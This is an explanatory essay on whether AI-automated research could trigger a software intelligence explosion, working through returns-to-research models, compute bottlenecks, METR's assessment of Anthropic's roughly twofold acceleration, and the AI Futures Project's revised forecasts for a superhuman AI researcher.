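More research labour doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers find the easy improvements first. What matters is whether each improvement adds enough research effort to pay for the next, harder one. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expresses this as a ratio. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

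$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

If $r$ is 2, doubling the total research effort buys two doublings of efficiency. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

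$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 3rd | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4th | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| 5th | 96 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and fizzles out when it is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat whether $r$ is above 1 as the central question, but the data are too poor to settle it. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Better training data may also account for much of the apparent improvement in algorithms.

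### Adding compute for experiments

The table assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt's model, which comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, includes both:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the compute available for research. Fourfold labour means that AI helps the company as much as if its staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. This is a much stronger claim than saying that staff write four times as much code.

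| Research labour | Research compute | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | unchanged | 2.1 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | unchanged | 3.5 times |

Doubling the speed of progress with unchanged compute takes about 3.5 times the labour. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) guessed the same figure in July.

A runaway loop is also harder to start in this model. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the AI workforce multiplies the speed of progress by only $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, so $r$ would have to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1. The true threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

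### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a real lab comes from an assessment METR published on November 5, 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they had scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

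Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on the benchmark estimate of 1.9 times and partly on the redacted evidence.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

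So far, AI has mostly helped people do research faster. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although some researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. The company said publicly in August that the speed-up was still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

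It is harder to measure how much faster the researchers themselves have become. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. People are poor judges of this, and METR gave the polls little weight. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a more careful method, in which people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and had eight hours of active time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain from a model released only four months later. But it comes from one engineering task with an easily measured result, and the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

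### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress must have taken a far larger increase in research labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

AI ability depends on training compute as well as software. If software normally supplies half of progress and the other half doesn't speed up, software has to advance three times as fast for the overall pace to double, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this software speedup. If labour and research compute matter equally, and compute hasn't sped up, labour has to grow by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new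 pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies Anthropic's research labour about tenfold.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the poll was informal and Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption about compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but labs also use compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas worth testing, so the lab has a strong incentive to give them three times the compute. In Greenblatt's model, labour then accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45%.

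Applying this split to METR's figure attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (55% of 80%), 36% to research compute and 20% to other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, explains the split and its main weakness. Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of research compute costs the same, but a lab has to buy more chips or take them from customers and training runs. If the cost of each extra unit rises steeply, the lab will add less compute, and AI's share of the acceleration will be larger. That share would reach 80% if the cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute.

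The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added research compute only because AI had produced more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and METR's 80% could still be right. But an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would have to continue even when the lab couldn't get more chips, so Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting one. Better software can multiply the number of automated researchers within days, whereas building a data centre takes much longer.

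### The case that experiments hold progress back

Greenblatt's model lets a lab substitute labour for scarce compute without limit. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, doubts this is possible. AI can cut the time needed to write and debug an experiment from days to hours, but the experiment still needs cluster time, power and clean data, so faster researchers mostly lengthen the queue for the machines.

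Suppose researchers' work takes up 55% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other 45%. If AI makes the work $L$ times as fast and doesn't change the waiting, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.55/L + 0.45}.$$

| Research labour | Greenblatt's model | Fixed waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |
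| Unlimited | unlimited | 2.2 times |

The two models differ modestly at the levels of labour that staff report today, but enormously at the levels that full automation would bring. A lab's research could therefore accelerate for a year as Greenblatt's model predicts, then abruptly stop accelerating.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic already rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, because labour sped up and compute did not. This inference depends on the same disputed assumption about research compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers ten times the labour and twice the compute, the waiting-time model would predict a speed-up of 3.6 times, more than enough to explain METR's result. So if Tadepalli is right, the evidence against strict bottlenecks largely disappears. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck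 later, and thinks this was always the most plausible version of the view.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's explanation is that the lab can move more chips into research. That could continue for a year or so, but like the early growth in RL compute, it has to slow once research uses a large share of the chips.

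Better researchers could also get more from each experiment by choosing better ones, testing ideas at smaller scale, and stopping failures early. The main uncertainty here is how much more they could get. The time spent waiting for experiments would fall along with the time spent on labour if most useful ideas can be tested with little compute, but not if the important ones work only in large models.

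### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in pretraining efficiency grew with the amount of compute. Estimates of $r$ based on past progress could therefore be too high, because algorithms became more valuable after their discovery as labs scaled up their training runs. New algorithms would not get this boost during an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

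Davidson uses invented numbers to show the size of the error. A lab trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the lab had used the new algorithms with only the 2025 budget, the old ones could have matched the result with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. That is about a quarter fewer doublings of efficiency. The correction would reduce an $r$ of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

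Davidson thinks the real error is small, because labs probably measure their progress every few months. Compute would then grow only a little between measurements, so only that small growth would be credited to new algorithms. He asks labs to publish results for new algorithms at the old scale, which would let outsiders correct the error.

Larger training runs may also show which new ideas work, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might gain less from each discovery and also make fewer of them. Frequent measurement doesn't remove this second effect, and Davidson accepts that it could slow progress a lot. It is a stronger reason to doubt an explosion than the error in measuring $r$, though it would slow a lab less if the lab kept buying chips.

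### How long each round takes

In the $r = 2$ column of the first table, the first ten doublings take just under 20 months and the next ten take 19 days. If this continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 20.5 months, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this singular growth because the curve approaches a vertical line.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Those models neglect the generation time, which is the time one round of improvement takes. A lab has to find an improvement, build it into a model, test the model and put it to work before the next round can benefit. Growth can be singular only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With $r = 2$, the twentieth doubling would have to take six hours.

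If no doubling can take less than a month, the same loop takes about 32 months instead of 20.5 to complete 20 doublings. That is still extremely fast, since 20 doublings equal about ten years of growth in training compute.

Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical. Suppose each round takes a month, but the first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. After five months, efficiency has grown 32,768-fold, compared with 32-fold if every round had only doubled it. A minimum time per round therefore rules out infinite growth but doesn't guarantee a manageable pace. It gives people a last chance to stop between rounds, if somebody examines each new model before using it to build the next.

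### Faster, accelerating or sudden

Automated research could lead to a faster steady trend, smooth acceleration, or a jump. The table shows how many years ahead of the old trend AI would be in an invented example of each. In the first, the pace doubles and stays at that level. In the second, it doubles again every year. In the third, the pace doubles once, but a model worth an extra ten years of progress arrives in the second year.

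| End of year | Doubled pace | Pace that keeps doubling | Jump in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 26 | 14 |

All three look the same after one year, which is roughly how long Anthropic's acceleration has lasted. METR estimates that the company is about a year ahead of its old trend, a lead it built up over several models. This is a trend break, but it is unknown whether the pace will level off or keep rising.

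Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. The findings show that better models add a lot of research labour, but provide much less evidence about how far that labour can go without more compute.

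The timing of releases can turn a smooth acceleration into a jump. If a lab releases a model every six months and works at 21 times the old pace, each model will be ten years further ahead of the old trend than the last. If efficiency doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold between releases. That is equivalent to three years of growth in compute, so $D$ would be about 2.5 years. Reaching ten years would take either much faster rounds or growing gains per round. A lab that automated its research might also stop releasing its best models, and outsiders could then miss the whole acceleration.

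So far, public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) show less acceleration than Anthropic's internal scores. But the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may be an early sign of more acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecast sharply because of METR's assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the group's timelines only slightly. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts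 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group calculates that METR's figures imply progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
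| Extend the growth in staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress any further, so the forecast of a superhuman researcher doesn't require an intelligence explosion. But their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the data come from Anthropic and the estimate in the last row depends on METR's guess about AI's share. If that share is 44% instead of 80%, the speed-up from AI falls from $2^{0.8}$, or 1.7 times, to $2^{0.44}$, or about 1.4 times. That would still exceed the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according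 to Mowshowitz, but it would be much closer to what the group's model predicted.

The forecast also requires AI to master the parts of research that people still lead. According to Anthropic's figures, AI is very quickly taking over work that people direct. Choosing which questions to pursue may be harder to learn, because an experiment can take months to show whether the choice was good, and RL has few such outcomes to train on. The group assumes in its methods that this skill will keep improving at its recent rate. This assumption is the one most likely to delay the forecast dates if it is wrong.
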